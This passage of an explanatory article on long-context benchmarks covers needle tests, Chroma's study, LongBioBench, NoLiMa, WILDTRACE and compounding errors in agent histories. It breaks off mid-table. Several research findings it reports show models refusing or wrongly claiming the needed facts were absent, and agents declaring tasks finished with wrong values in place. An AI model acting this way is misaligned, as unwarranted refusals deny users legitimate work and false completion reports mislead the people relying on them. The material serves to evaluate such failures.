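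Declining to answer can also be the right response. If a contract contains a sentence declaring a public holiday, that sentence is probably a mistake or an attempt to mislead the reader. A needle test scores a model that declines for this reason as if it had failed to recall the sentence.

### Two meanings of coherence

People use "coherent" for two properties of a test context. One is whether the sentences of the haystack follow from one another, and the other is how well the needle, or planted fact, matches its surroundings in subject, style and place in the argument. Claude 2.1 had trouble with a needle that fitted badly into essays that were themselves coherent.

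A tester can vary these properties separately. In the backup example, the fact is that the nightly backup goes to K4.

| | The fact fits | The fact is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent haystack | A report on moving the servers reaches K4 in its fourth section | The K4 sentence interrupts an essay about growing beans |
| Shuffled haystack | The report's sentences come in random order, with the K4 sentence among them | The essay's sentences come in random order, with the K4 sentence among them |

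The separation isn't perfect, because fit includes the fact's place in the argument. Shuffled text has no argument, so in the bottom row a fact can match its surroundings only in subject and style.

### Needles that resemble the question or the haystack

Chroma varied both properties in its July 2025 report on 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. Chroma sells software that retrieves relevant passages for language models, so it benefits if people believe that long contexts are unreliable. It released its code, which lets others check the results.

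The project began when Chroma's lead author, reading accumulated records of an agent's work on programming tasks, noticed that the agent repeated mistakes and forgot critical information as it went on. The team then switched to artificial tests so that only length would vary.

Chroma tested each kind of needle and haystack at 8 input lengths and 11 needle positions, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers. One haystack consisted of Graham's essays, with the question "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" The other consisted of research papers, with a question about software that re-sorts search results.

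Chroma checked that neither haystack already answered its question, then wrote eight needles for each. All eight were on a common theme of the haystack, but they differed in how closely they resembled the question. To measure this, Chroma used embedding models, which turn a text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors with similar directions. The similarity of a question q and a needle n is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

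sim(q, n) = (q · n) / (|q| |n|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors have the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Averaged over five embedding models, it ranged from 0.445 to 0.775 for the essay needles and from 0.521 to 0.829 for the paper needles.

On short inputs, the better models did well with all the needles. As the haystack grew, accuracy fell faster for needles that resembled the question less. A needle that repeats the question's words, as Kamradt's does, therefore makes a model look more robust to length than it would look with a vaguer question. The needle's position made no notable difference to accuracy, although it did in Kamradt's grids.

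Chroma then took a needle that closely resembled its question and added distractors. The essay needle states that the classmate's best tip was to write every week. Its four distractors give

- the best tip from a college professor,
- the worst advice from the classmate,
- the best advice from a classmate in high school, and
- advice that the narrator once thought was the classmate's best, "but not anymore".

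A single distractor lowered accuracy, all four lowered it further, and the damage grew with length. Some distractors did more harm than others. When Chroma placed the essay needle among the papers, the most common wrong answers came from distractors 2 and 3. If the numbering follows the order above, these are the worst advice and the high school classmate. The last distractor most resembles an outdated value in a working history, since the writer withdraws it in the text, and models apparently chose it less often. Claude models gave the fewest wrong answers and often replied that they couldn't find an answer. GPT models gave the most wrong answers, often confidently.

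Chroma put each set of needles into each haystack to vary the fit. It measured fit as a needle's average similarity to the five haystack passages that resembled it most.

| Haystack | Needles | Similarity to haystack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graham's essays | Essay needles | 0.529 | Clearly worse |
| Graham's essays | Paper needles | 0.368 | Clearly better |
| Research papers | Paper needles | 0.654 | About the same |
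| Research papers | Essay needles | 0.394 | About the same |

In the essays, models did better with needles that were out of place, the opposite of Claude 2.1's result. In the papers, whether the needle fit made almost no difference, even though the gap in similarity was larger (0.26, compared with 0.16 in the essays). Chroma concluded that the effect isn't uniform and that two topics are too few for a general rule.

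A simpler explanation may be that the paper needles are easier to find in any haystack. The two sets of needles come with different questions, and the paper needles resemble theirs more closely, which should make them easier. If they are easier by d points and being out of place adds f points, the paper needles lead by d + f in the essays, where they have both advantages. In the papers, the essay needles are out of place, so the lead shrinks to d − f. If d and f are about equal, being out of place could help equally in both haystacks and still produce what Chroma found, a clear gap in the essays and none in the papers.

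Even so, something other than the misfit might be the cause. Essays that often discuss writing contain more text that resembles a tip about writing, so a needle that fits is also surrounded by more similar text.

### Declining to answer when the facts belong

Chroma also used LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about a user's earlier chats with an assistant. Chroma removed 38 ambiguous or unanswerable questions and kept 306. The full version of each prompt contains a chat history of about 113,000 tokens, while the focused version contains only the parts needed for the answer, about 300 tokens.

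Every model did better on the focused version. The gap was largest for the Claude models, mainly because they declined to answer. When asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history didn't provide the dates, although it did. The dates came from a chat like the rest of the history, so the kind of mismatch Anthropic described is unlikely to explain the error. A model that declines too readily in long contexts may do so whether or not the fact fits its surroundings.

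Letting models reason before answering raised scores on both versions but didn't close the gap. The comparison can't isolate the cause of the gap because the full version is nearly 400 times as long, contains distractors and requires the model to find the evidence.

In another experiment, models had to copy a meaningless text: between 25 and 10,000 repetitions of a word such as "apple", with one different word, such as "apples", somewhere among them. They copied less accurately as the text grew, and they were most likely to put the different word in the right place when it came near the beginning. This is the only one of Chroma's experiments in which the model's own output makes up much of the context, about half by the end of a successful attempt.

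The odd word sometimes interfered with the task. From about 2,500 words, Claude Opus 4 often pointed out the odd word before either continuing or stopping, and it refused the task in 2.89 percent of attempts. At around 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B started writing that it needed a break and might go to the beach.

### Shuffled haystacks

Chroma tested haystack coherence by leaving the essays and papers in their original order in one version and shuffling all their sentences in the other. It expected models to do better with the original order, because a planted fact should stand out more when it interrupts an argument than when it sits among unconnected sentences.

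Instead, all 18 models did better on average with shuffled text, for every combination of needle and haystack. Chroma's project page describes the improvement as slight. Chroma suggests that the structure of a text may influence how attention works, especially in long inputs, but leaves the mechanism to future research.

Shuffling the sentences keeps the length, vocabulary and subject the same, and it leaves any one-sentence distractor intact. The attention formula therefore weighs the needle against the same sentences in either order. If attention explains the improvement, shuffling must have changed the scores of those sentences or of the needle.

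Anthropic's account of Claude 2.1 suggests another explanation. A model may be less likely to use a sentence that interrupts a coherent text, but in a shuffled text the needle is no more out of place than any other sentence. If so, most of the extra failures in the original order should be refusals, and Anthropic's added words should remove most of the difference between the two orders. A tester could check both predictions with Chroma's code. Shuffling also helped when the needle shared the haystack's theme, which is evidence against this explanation, although such a needle can still interrupt an argument.

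No one seems to have repeated the sentence shuffling on 2026 models, and Chroma notes that its results describe the models of July 2025. A replication would need a harder task than finding one fact, because a model that already answers almost every question correctly has little room to improve when the text is shuffled.

In the closest later experiment, from October 2025, Li and colleagues shuffled whole articles in search results but kept the sentences within each article in order. Some models did better with the ranked order than with the shuffled one, and others did worse. But ranking tends to move the needed articles toward the beginning, so the comparison tests position more than coherence.

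If shuffling has the same effect on current models, tests with disconnected filler slightly overstate how well a model finds facts in connected text, such as an agent's history. But an effect this small probably matters little compared with the effect of distractors.

### Biographies among biographies

Yang and colleagues designed LongBioBench so that the needle would fit the surrounding text. The benchmark consists entirely of invented biographies. A script gives each person a name, date and place of birth, hobby, university, field of study and city of work, then inserts these into sentence templates written by people. In the standard version, every sentence repeats the full name, as in "The hobby of Andrew Xavier Jimenez is radio-controlled model collecting."

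The biographies average about 106 tokens, and a context of 128,000 tokens holds about 1,250 of them. The needle is one biography, and the question asks for a detail from it. Harder versions ask for details about two, five or ten people, and an answer counts only if every detail is correct. At 2,000 tokens, nearly all the models did almost perfectly on nearly all the tasks, so their failures in longer contexts come from the added length.

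To test whether it matters that facts fit the surrounding text, Yang and colleagues moved the needed biographies into Graham's essays and asked the same questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a small open model for long contexts, scored higher with the essays every time. Its score among biographies was 7.9 percent lower when it had to find one detail, and 28.3 and 88.9 percent lower in harder tasks with more to find. The researchers concluded that models use the mismatch between needle and haystack as a shortcut, and rely on it more as tasks get harder.

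Part of this growth is simple arithmetic. Suppose the gaps are percentage points, and the model always finds a single detail in the essays but finds it 92.1 percent of the time among biographies, a gap of 7.9 points. If errors are independent, it gets all the details right among biographies 84.8 percent of the time for two people, 66.3 percent for five and 43.9 percent for ten. The gap grows to 15, 34 and 56 points even though the model is just as likely to find each detail. This could account for the gap of 28.3 but not the gap of 88.9, so something else makes the model do much worse on the harder tasks among biographies.

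That may be due to competition from similar biographies rather than how well a biography fits its surroundings. When Jimenez's is the only biography in 128,000 tokens of essays, a model can ignore the name in the question and still find the right hobby by looking for any hobby in biography form. Among 1,250 biographies, it has to match the name exactly. This is difficult because the script combines 100 first names, 100 middle names and 100 last names, so on average about 37 other people in such a context share at least one name with Jimenez.

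In Liu's tests, small models still scored 97 to 100 percent when the surrounding statements shared only the format of the evidence. But the longest of these contexts held only about 160 statements, while a full LongBioBench context has around 7,500, many of them about people with similar names.

Another experiment by Yang and colleagues shows directly that competition matters in LongBioBench. They kept the length and the task fixed and varied how often the other biographies mentioned the kind of detail in the question. The same Qwen model did worse as these mentions became more frequent, especially when it had to calculate an age difference rather than only look up a detail. Since the surrounding text was always biographies, a change in how well the facts fit their surroundings can't easily explain the decline.

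### An experiment to separate fit from competition

In LongBioBench, the target fact fits its surroundings and has many distractors, while in the essay version it fits poorly and has few. To find out which property causes the gap, a tester would also need to try a good fit with few distractors and a poor fit with many. All four conditions could use the same essays, length and question, such as "What is Jimenez's hobby?"

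| | Few distractors | Many distractors |
|---|---|---|
| High fit | An anecdote in one essay mentions Jimenez's hobby, and no other hobbies come up | The same anecdote, with other people's hobbies in anecdotes throughout the essays |
| Low fit | A template sentence about Jimenez's hobby interrupts an essay | The same template sentence, with other people's hobbies in anecdotes throughout the essays |

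The distractors have to fit the essays in both rows. If the tester scattered a hundred template biographies among the essays, the needle would be one of many out-of-place passages, so being out of place would no longer distinguish it.

If models use the mismatch as a shortcut, they should do better with low fit than with high fit in both columns. If only competition matters, fit should make no difference, and scores should drop when there are many distractors. A mismatch may also help only when there are many distractors, since a model with nothing to confuse with the needle doesn't need the extra clue. Foreign needles would then be most misleading in the hard tests that are meant to be realistic.

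The anecdote and the template sentence should resemble the question equally closely, because Chroma found that this resemblance affects how fast accuracy falls. The answers should be words rather than numbers, because Yang and colleagues found that some models, including InternLM3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, retrieve dates of birth more reliably than other details.

The tester should also count refusals separately from wrong answers. A model may find a sentence more easily when it doesn't belong in the surrounding text, but may also be less likely to rely on it. If the two effects are equally strong, they cancel out in the accuracy score, and whether the sentence fits its surroundings appears not to matter.

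## Questions that require inference from dispersed evidence

A fact can fit its surroundings and still be easy to find because the question repeats its words. For example, the LongBioBench question about Jimenez's hobby and the sentence that answers it both contain his name and the word "hobby". But people who ask about a long document often don't know its wording, and the answer may require combining several passages.

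### Finding a fact by its words

Because Kamradt's question repeats words from the needle, a model can answer by finding where those words appeared earlier and copying the rest of the sentence. Attention is well suited to this because some heads give very high scores to earlier occurrences of the same token. If the words appear nowhere else in the haystack, the model hardly needs to understand the sentence.

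In *NoLiMa*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) calculated the share of a question's words that also appear in the text containing the answer, since this overlap helps a model find it. The share was 91 percent for Kamradt's test, 57 percent for RULER's single-needle task and 55 percent for BABILong. They reduced it to 7 percent in their own benchmark, NoLiMa.

Chroma quotes a typical NoLiMa question, "Which character has been to Helsinki?" The needle is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum." The question and needle share no useful words. Answering "Yuki" requires knowing that Kiasma is in Helsinki and inferring that someone who lives next to it has been to the city. Some questions need another step. If Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, which is in Dresden, the question may be who has been to the state of Saxony. Others, such as who can't eat fish-based meals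 when one character is vegan, rely on common sense.

NoLiMa has 58 pairs of questions and needles. Its haystacks consist of random snippets, each shorter than 250 tokens, from ten openly licensed books. Modarressi and colleagues removed sentences with words too close to those in the questions, along with passages that suggested a different answer. They placed each needle at 26 depths in five haystacks, which makes 7,540 trials per context length. A model's base score is its accuracy in contexts of at most 1,000 tokens.

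| Model | Base score | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.0 | 87.5 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 89.2 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6 | 63.9 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3 | 72.1 | 42.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5 | 61.7 | 29.8 |

At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models in the main comparison scored less than half their base score. GPT-4.1, which the researchers tested later, fell to 64.7 percent at 128,000 tokens. Chroma objects that 72.4 percent of the pairs require outside knowledge, so NoLiMa tests two abilities at once. But a model that doesn't know where Kiasma is should fail in short contexts too. Because the base scores were high, missing knowledge can't explain most of the decline.

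### Whether the search or the inference fails

Modarressi and colleagues then kept the needles and haystacks and changed only the questions. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B at 32,000 tokens.

| Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mentions the landmark itself | 98.5% |
| Requires one step of inference | 56.2% |
| Requires one step, with four names to choose from | 93.1% |
| Requires two steps of inference | 25.9% |
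| Requires two steps, with four names to choose from | 87.2% |

With four names to choose from, the model still has to connect the landmark with the city or state, but it also has a name to search for and a 25 percent chance of guessing correctly. Guessing alone can't explain a rise from 25.9 to 87.2 percent, so the model could usually make the inference once it had a word that led it to the needle. NoLiMa therefore seems to measure search by meaning more than reasoning.

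The attention formula may explain why this search gets harder as contexts grow. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the evidence scores 12 when the question repeats its words and 9 when the two are related only in meaning, while every filler token scores 0.

| Link between question and evidence | Share with 1,000 filler tokens | Share with 32,000 filler tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.99 | 0.84 |
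| Meaning only | 0.89 | 0.20 |

The evidence gets most of the model's attention in the short context whether or not its wording matches the question, but in the long one only when the wording matches. Neutral filler that barely affects a lookup can therefore seriously reduce accuracy when the question is worded differently from the evidence.

One of the group's experiments supports this account. They always placed the needle within the last 2,000 tokens and lengthened only the text before it. Llama's accuracy on two-step questions still fell as the context grew, and distance can't explain the decline because the needle stayed equally far from the question. The decline is consistent with the formula, in which every additional token takes some of the attention regardless of its position.

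Models also did worse when the landmark came before the name, as in "The Kiasma museum is next to where Yuki lives." A model processes each token using only the text up to that point, so what it computes for "Kiasma" can include "Yuki" only if the name comes first. Modarressi and colleagues suggest that otherwise the model has to rely on a weaker signal stored with the name.

Shared words can also mislead models. When the researchers added an irrelevant sentence about a newspaper article on Dresden, GPT-4o's effective length, the longest context at which it kept 85 percent of its base score, fell from 8,000 tokens to 1,000. Reasoning before answering helped but didn't solve the problem. On the ten hardest pairs, the score of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 fell from 99.9 percent to 31.1 percent at 32,000 tokens, although the researchers limited its reasoning and answer to 1,536 tokens.

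These results describe the models of 2024 and early 2025. Developers of the leading 2026 models don't seem to publish NoLiMa scores. In June 2026, LLM Stats' *NoLiMa 32K* listed only the small open model *MiniCPM-SALA* (2026), at 54.5 percent, and the site's *NoLiMa 64K* listed that model at 42.9 percent. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses the benchmark to study how models work, looking in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3.1 for attention heads that retrieve by meaning.

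NoLiMa requires more inference than earlier needle-in-a-haystack tests, but its context is no more natural. The needle is still a single out-of-place sentence, often introduced by a word such as "Actually", and the surrounding text is a string of unconnected snippets. NoLiMa also removes passages that resemble the question or suggest other answers, which leaves fewer distracting passages than most real documents contain.

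### Evidence that the author of a document left in place

*WILDTRACE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) tests models on dispersed evidence, meaning facts needed for one answer that were already far apart in the original document, not planted there for the test. Its 481 tasks come from 214 sources, which include English incident reports, lesser-known English fiction and Chinese literature. A few of the sources are longer than a million tokens.

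The researchers found the evidence before they wrote the questions:

1. Software split each document into overlapping windows of about 25,000 characters.
2. A language model listed the people, events, times and quotations in each window, with a position or quotation to support every entry.
3. Rules and a language model proposed links between entries, such as one event causing another. The researchers kept a link only if the text supported it.
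4. Searches through this network of links turned up groups of distant passages that jointly supported a conclusion.
5. The question, the reference answer and the scoring criteria came last.

A tester who starts with the question has to find or invent facts to fit it, and chooses where to put them. In WILDTRACE, the document's author determined where the clues appear and what similar passages surround them. However, a language model did much of the searching, so connections that such models tend to miss are probably underrepresented.

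Chen and colleagues distinguish seven relations among clues. The example questions in this table are invented and return to the backup server.

| Relation | Tasks | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward chain | 73 | Follow facts that lead from one to the next | Which server took over from the one that replaced K2? |
| Intersection | 71 | Find the one thing that meets several scattered conditions | Which server has spare disks, runs at night and is in the second building? |
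| Temporal reconstruction | 71 | Work out the order of events told out of order | Did the disk fill up before or after the alarm was switched off? |
| Causal attribution | 67 | Combine the factors behind one outcome | Why did the backup fail? |
| Comparison | 67 | Compare two cases in the same respect | How did the March failure differ from the one in May? |
| Counterfactual | 67 | Follow what happened and what would have happened otherwise | What would the team have lost without the move to K4? |
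| Abductive inference | 65 | Infer an unstated explanation for several observations | What explains both the missing log and the late alarm? |

Two people relabeled 98 tasks by relation without seeing the original labels, and each matched the originals about 90 percent of the time. The categories are therefore reasonably clear, although they can overlap, since a causal question can contain a chain and a counterfactual question usually involves causes.

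### How seven in eight candidates failed

The search produced 3,506 candidates, and only 13.7 percent of them became tasks. Many questions that appear to need several passages don't.

The researchers first tested each question on strong models without the document. They rejected the question if any model produced the core of the answer, since that answer might have come from memory of the plot or a guess based on general knowledge. This removed 38 percent of the candidate questions. The filter doesn't rule out partial memorization of a book, and a vague memory of the plot could still help a model find the relevant passages.

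Next, the researchers removed each clue in turn. If the remaining clues still determined the answer, the missing one wasn't necessary. They tried each clue by itself and rejected questions that a single passage could answer. They also checked that the clues were far enough apart and that no sentence elsewhere in the document stated the conclusion.

The question also had to be answerable. Strong models received all the passages containing clues, but nothing else from the document, and had to recover the core of the answer. Human reviewers then compared each remaining question with the source.

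### Jack Tanerton and Mamie Lee

In one task, the model has to compare two episodes from a literary source of about 950,000 tokens. In both, missing communication makes an innocent person look guilty. One episode is Jack Tanerton's departure on the ship *Rose of Delhi*, and the other is Mamie Lee's disputed marriage to James West. Five passages contain the evidence.

| Position in the text | What happens |
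|---|---|
| 9.2% | Aunt Dean burns Jack's farewell letter and the Rector's letter forbidding him to sail |
| 9.3% | The family thinks Jack disobeyed, and he nearly loses his inheritance |
| 80.2% | Mamie comes home with a child but no proof of marriage |
| 81.5% | James returns with the marriage certificate from Bristol |
| 81.6% | James's letters to Ireland, his war wound and his discharge explain his silence |

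The two episodes are about 670,000 tokens apart. They may be fairly easy to find, because the question includes the names of the characters and the ship. NoLiMa provides less help of this kind.

The difficult part is explaining how the episodes differ. Jack looks guilty because Aunt Dean deliberately destroyed the letters, so he never received the refusal he seemed to defy. Mamie looks guilty by accident, because she had no proof of her marriage and the war kept her husband from reaching her. No passage states this contrast, so a model could quote all five passages and still not answer the question.

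Gemini 3.1 Pro drew the contrast and scored 96.7 out of 100. GPT-5.1 scored 45.7, having recovered parts of the story of Jack's letters but not how Mamie was cleared. Qwen3.7-Plus scored 36.7 because it recognized the common theme of missing communication but merged the burned letters, the marriage proof and the wartime letters into one general misunderstanding. GPT-5.1's answer is consistent with failing to find passages, while Qwen's looks more like failing to relate them. Kamradt's test can detect only the first kind of failure, because the model only has to repeat the needle.

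### Results by relation and length

Chen and colleagues gave 18 models the question followed by the complete document. Three other models graded the answers against the scoring criteria, without access to the document. Experts rescored 60 of the answers, and their scores differed from the graders' by about 14 points on average. The differences went in both directions and canceled out, so averages over many tasks are more reliable than the score for a single answer.

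Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 75.3 percent, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 72.6 and GPT-5.5 with 71.0. The margins of error overlap, so the order of these three isn't certain. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were not among the 18 models tested. Some of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models, and one of the graders was a Qwen model, but excluding that grader changed no model's average by more than 1.8 points.

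Low averages are harder to interpret. MiniMax-M2.7 scored zero when a source was too long for its context window, as on the task about Jack and Mamie, so its overall score of 28.9 percent reflects both the size of that window and its ability to reason.

Across all 18 models, intersection tasks averaged about 70 percent and comparisons 61. Chains, causes, event order and unstated explanations all averaged about 53 or 54 percent, and counterfactuals were lowest at 49. Differences in document length are unlikely to explain this ranking, since each type of task appears at every length up to a million tokens. Intersections are probably easier partly because each condition narrows the search independently, whereas in a counterfactual the model has to keep two versions of events apart, and an early mistake affects every consequence it derives.

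Chen and colleagues describe a gradual decline with length, interrupted by local recoveries. The decline is uneven in their results for the six best models. The averages below combine their scores for the seven relations, weighted by number of tasks.

| Document length in tokens | Average of the six best models |
|---|---|
| Up to 128,000 | 85% |
| 128,000 to 181,000 | 70% |
| 181,000 to 256,000 | 70% |
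| 256,000 to 362,000 | 67% |
| 362,000 to 512,000 | 71% |
| 512,000 to 724,000 | 62% |
| 724,000 to 1 million | 71% |

Most of the loss comes right after 128,000 tokens. These models did about as well on documents of nearly a million tokens as on documents of 150,000. But each row contains different documents and questions, so a recovery may only mean that some of the longer books had easier questions. In the researchers' analysis of individual scores, length alone explained 13 percent of the variation, but only 3 percent beyond what the model, the relation and other task features explained.

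### The missing padded version

A score of 75.3 percent doesn't show how much harder natural dispersion makes a task, because WILDTRACE has no padded version of the same questions. For Jack and Mamie, a tester would need to compare three contexts:

- The five passages alone.
- The same passages at the same positions in 950,000 tokens of unrelated fiction.
- The original text.

The difference between the first two would measure how much length and irrelevant text hurt performance. The difference between the last two would measure only the net effect of the natural surroundings. In unrelated fiction, Jack's name would appear only in the inserted passages, making them easy to find. The original contains many other scenes with the same characters, which make the evidence harder to pick out but also explain who Aunt Dean is and why she might burn a letter.

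Chen and colleagues used the first kind of context only to check their tasks, but it also helps with interpreting the failures. Strong models could recover the core of each answer from the passages alone, so a comparable model that fails on the full document is probably still capable of the inference. It may have missed a passage, or it may have found them all but lost the connection amid the rest of the text, and the scores don't show which.

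In *Context Is Not Comprehension*, Pan and Williams (2025) tested models on 1,000 problems, each in two forms. One form is a bare nested calculation, such as adding 2 and 1 and then choosing the larger of the result and 4. The other hides the same calculation in a machine-written story of about 10,000 tokens. In one example, an engineer records one crate of parts and later two more as the "Daily Cell Intake", but the story never gives the total. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved every bare calculation but only 55.3 percent of the story versions, and DeepSeek V3 fell from 93.7 to 25.1 percent.

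The arithmetic is the same, so its difficulty can't explain these declines. The stories add length and distracting details, and they require the model to turn prose into a calculation. This comparison also can't separate these effects, because it lacks a version that pads the short story fragments with unrelated text.

A padded version of WILDTRACE would fill this gap for reading tasks, but a finished document still differs from a history that accumulates as an agent works. A model that receives the whole text and answers one question loses points only on that answer if it misreads the burned letters. An agent that misreads a disk report early in its work may record the mistake in its notes and base the next fifty steps on it.

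## Histories that agents build up themselves

An agent is a model that works toward a goal by taking actions and reading the results. It writes much of its own context, so a mistake it makes at step 5 is still in its context at step 50.

### How an agent's context grows

An agent's context begins with an instruction. The model then writes one action at a time, and software carries out each action and adds the result to the context. In the backup example, the first rounds might look like this.

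| Step | What enters the context | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks the agent to fix the nightly backup | The backup failed |
| 2 | The agent checks the disk on K2 | The instruction |
| 3 | The check shows that K2 is 97 percent full | The action in step 2 |
| 4 | The agent tries to move the job to "K44" | The full disk, plus a typing error |
| 5 | An error message reports that K44 doesn't exist | The typing error |
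| 6 | The agent moves the job to K4 | The error message |
| 7 | The server confirms the move | The correction in step 6 |

One link between these steps runs through the text. The model draws each action a_t from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it,

P(a_t | o_1, a_1, …, a_(t−1), o_t),

where o stands for the instruction and the results. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, point out that a failed action can leave the environment exactly as it was and still affect every later decision, because the action and its error message stay in the context. Step 4 is an example.

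Earlier steps are also linked to later ones through the world outside the transcript. After step 7 the job runs on K4, even if someone deletes that step from the context. The transcript and the world can also disagree without any tampering, as Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. In 1,350 runs on a planning benchmark, agents declared the task finished 1,074 times. In 393 of those cases, a wrong value was in place and the agent had received a message confirming that it had set that value.

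Accumulated history also goes out of date. *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a mix of evidence about past states and the agent's own intermediate conclusions, which makes it hard to tell which facts still hold.

Neutral filler has neither kind of link, to the earlier steps or to the servers.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Small error rates compound over many steps, as they do over many facts. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of completing t steps without error is p^t. This chance falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is about 69 steps at 99 percent per-step accuracy and 693 at 99.9 percent.

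In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether p stays constant. Their prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 five-letter words a value between −99 and 99. Each turn names a word, and the model has to look up its value, add it to a running total and write the new total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Most models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

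Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right value to its own previous total, even when that total is wrong, so earlier mistakes don't automatically make later turns wrong. The decline could come from the longer context or from the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with answers from a script, in the same format, and chose what share of them was wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100.

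When every earlier answer was right, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone lowered their accuracy. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfectly accurate. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily, even for these three. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to models being trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which, after many mistakes, is another mistake.

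The scoring, taken literally, also penalizes a model that notices an old mistake and restores the true total. This probably explains little of the decline. When answering directly, much larger models couldn't add more than six values in one turn, so these models could hardly have recomputed a sum of 100 values.

Reasoning before answering removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which in thinking mode were equally accurate at turn 100 whether none or all of the earlier answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to pursue the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. The software also deletes their reasoning from earlier turns, and in the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models didn't refer back to their old answers. Asking ordinary models to think step by step didn't have the same benefit, and neither did asking models to check their previous total first.

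A script generated the errors in this experiment, and they looked like the model's own only because of their format. Evidence from real runs is less rigorous. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20 percent of failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33 percent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 percent on ALFWorld (household chores in a text simulation).

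### Failed actions compared with neutral turns

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of an agent's errors with neutral padding, using ALFWorld and the small model Qwen3-8B. In ordinary runs, the model succeeded 40.1 percent of the time when none of its actions failed, and 6.7 percent of the time when failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40 percent of the history. But hard tasks cause both more failed actions and more failed runs, so this gap doesn't isolate the effect of the errors.

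The researchers therefore stopped runs a quarter or half of the way through and inserted one to three turns before letting the model continue. The household and the number of remaining actions stayed the same. Some inserted turns were failed actions with error messages, and others were neutral turns with the same number of tokens. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points.

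| Inserted turns | Failed actions, a quarter through | Neutral turns, a quarter through | Failed actions, halfway | Neutral turns, halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −4.3 | −2.3 |
| 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | −6.0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | −8.8 | −5.9 |

Failed actions always did more harm than neutral text, by 1.9 to 3.8 points. But with three turns, neutral text alone caused about two thirds of the loss, so a tester who padded this agent's history with neutral turns would have found most of the damage but not all of it. The effect is far smaller than the 33-point gap in ordinary runs. This suggests that task difficulty explains much of that gap, although a struggling agent can accumulate many more than three failures.

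In very small models, the wording of the failed action seems to matter more than the error message. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes agents that repeat a call they have just seen fail. Rewriting the error message barely changed this tendency. When the same call had failed twice, the tendency grew by 3.33 nats, a factor of about 28.

A history can also contain successful corrections, which Sinha's artificial histories lack. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examines pairs of errors within the same run. Agents recovered on their own from 56.8 percent of the later errors, and from 76.0 percent when the earlier error was of the same type. This is consistent with agents using a recorded correction as an example. However, the figures are observational, and some types of error may be easier to recover from than others.

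Removing recorded errors from an agent's history can make its later work worse. Pakhomov and colleagues saved 319 states in which an agent had stored a wrong value, then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from each one. When a note named the mistake and gave the correct value, the models got 66 percent of the remaining items right, compared with 51 percent when they saw a neutral note of the same length. Rewriting the history so that the agent appeared to have stored the correct value lowered the share from 50 to 44 percent. The correct value was in the context both times, but in the second case the stored value was still wrong and nothing in the history showed that it needed fixing.

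Another experiment used simulated phone apps and varied both the message about a database change and the database itself. Compared with a failure message, a success message lowered the task completion rate from 45 to 28 percent when the change hadn't happened and raised it from 38 to 49 percent when it had. The failure message also stated that no data had changed, so the two messages differed in more than whether they were true. Even so, a tester who edits an agent's history has to edit the files and databases to match, or the test will measure how the model handles a contradiction. Sinha's running total avoids this problem because nothing in it exists outside the transcript.

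### Natural, padded and compressed histories

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, compared three ways of presenting the same work. The study has four families of artificial tasks:

- Ledger requires the model to keep several account balances up to date through a series of operations.
- Refchain requires it to follow one variable through a series of assignments mixed with distractors.
- Cipher requires it to apply a series of edits to a short string.
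- ToolQA requires it to walk along a hidden chain, using a tool to inspect each point and find out where the next one is.

Mittal tested nine models: Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, two Qwen2.5 models, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. For the first three families, problems had 2 to 32 operations, and each problem appeared in three forms. In the natural form, the model received one operation per turn and kept the full history. In the padded form, it received all the operations in one turn. In the compressed form, it received one operation per turn, but the software replaced older history with a summary of the current state.

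"Padded" has an unusual meaning here, because Mittal added no filler. In the padded form, the model got the whole list of operations at once, which removed the turns and the model's intermediate answers and didn't make the context longer.

Mittal measured the decline as a slope, the change in the log-odds of success each time the number of operations doubles. For a success rate s, the log-odds are ln(s/(1 − s)). Going from 2 to 32 operations takes four doublings. At the natural slope of −0.44, this lowers the log-odds from 2.20 to 0.44, which means a success rate of 90 percent falls to 61 percent.

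| Form of the history | Slope per doubling | Success after four doublings, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
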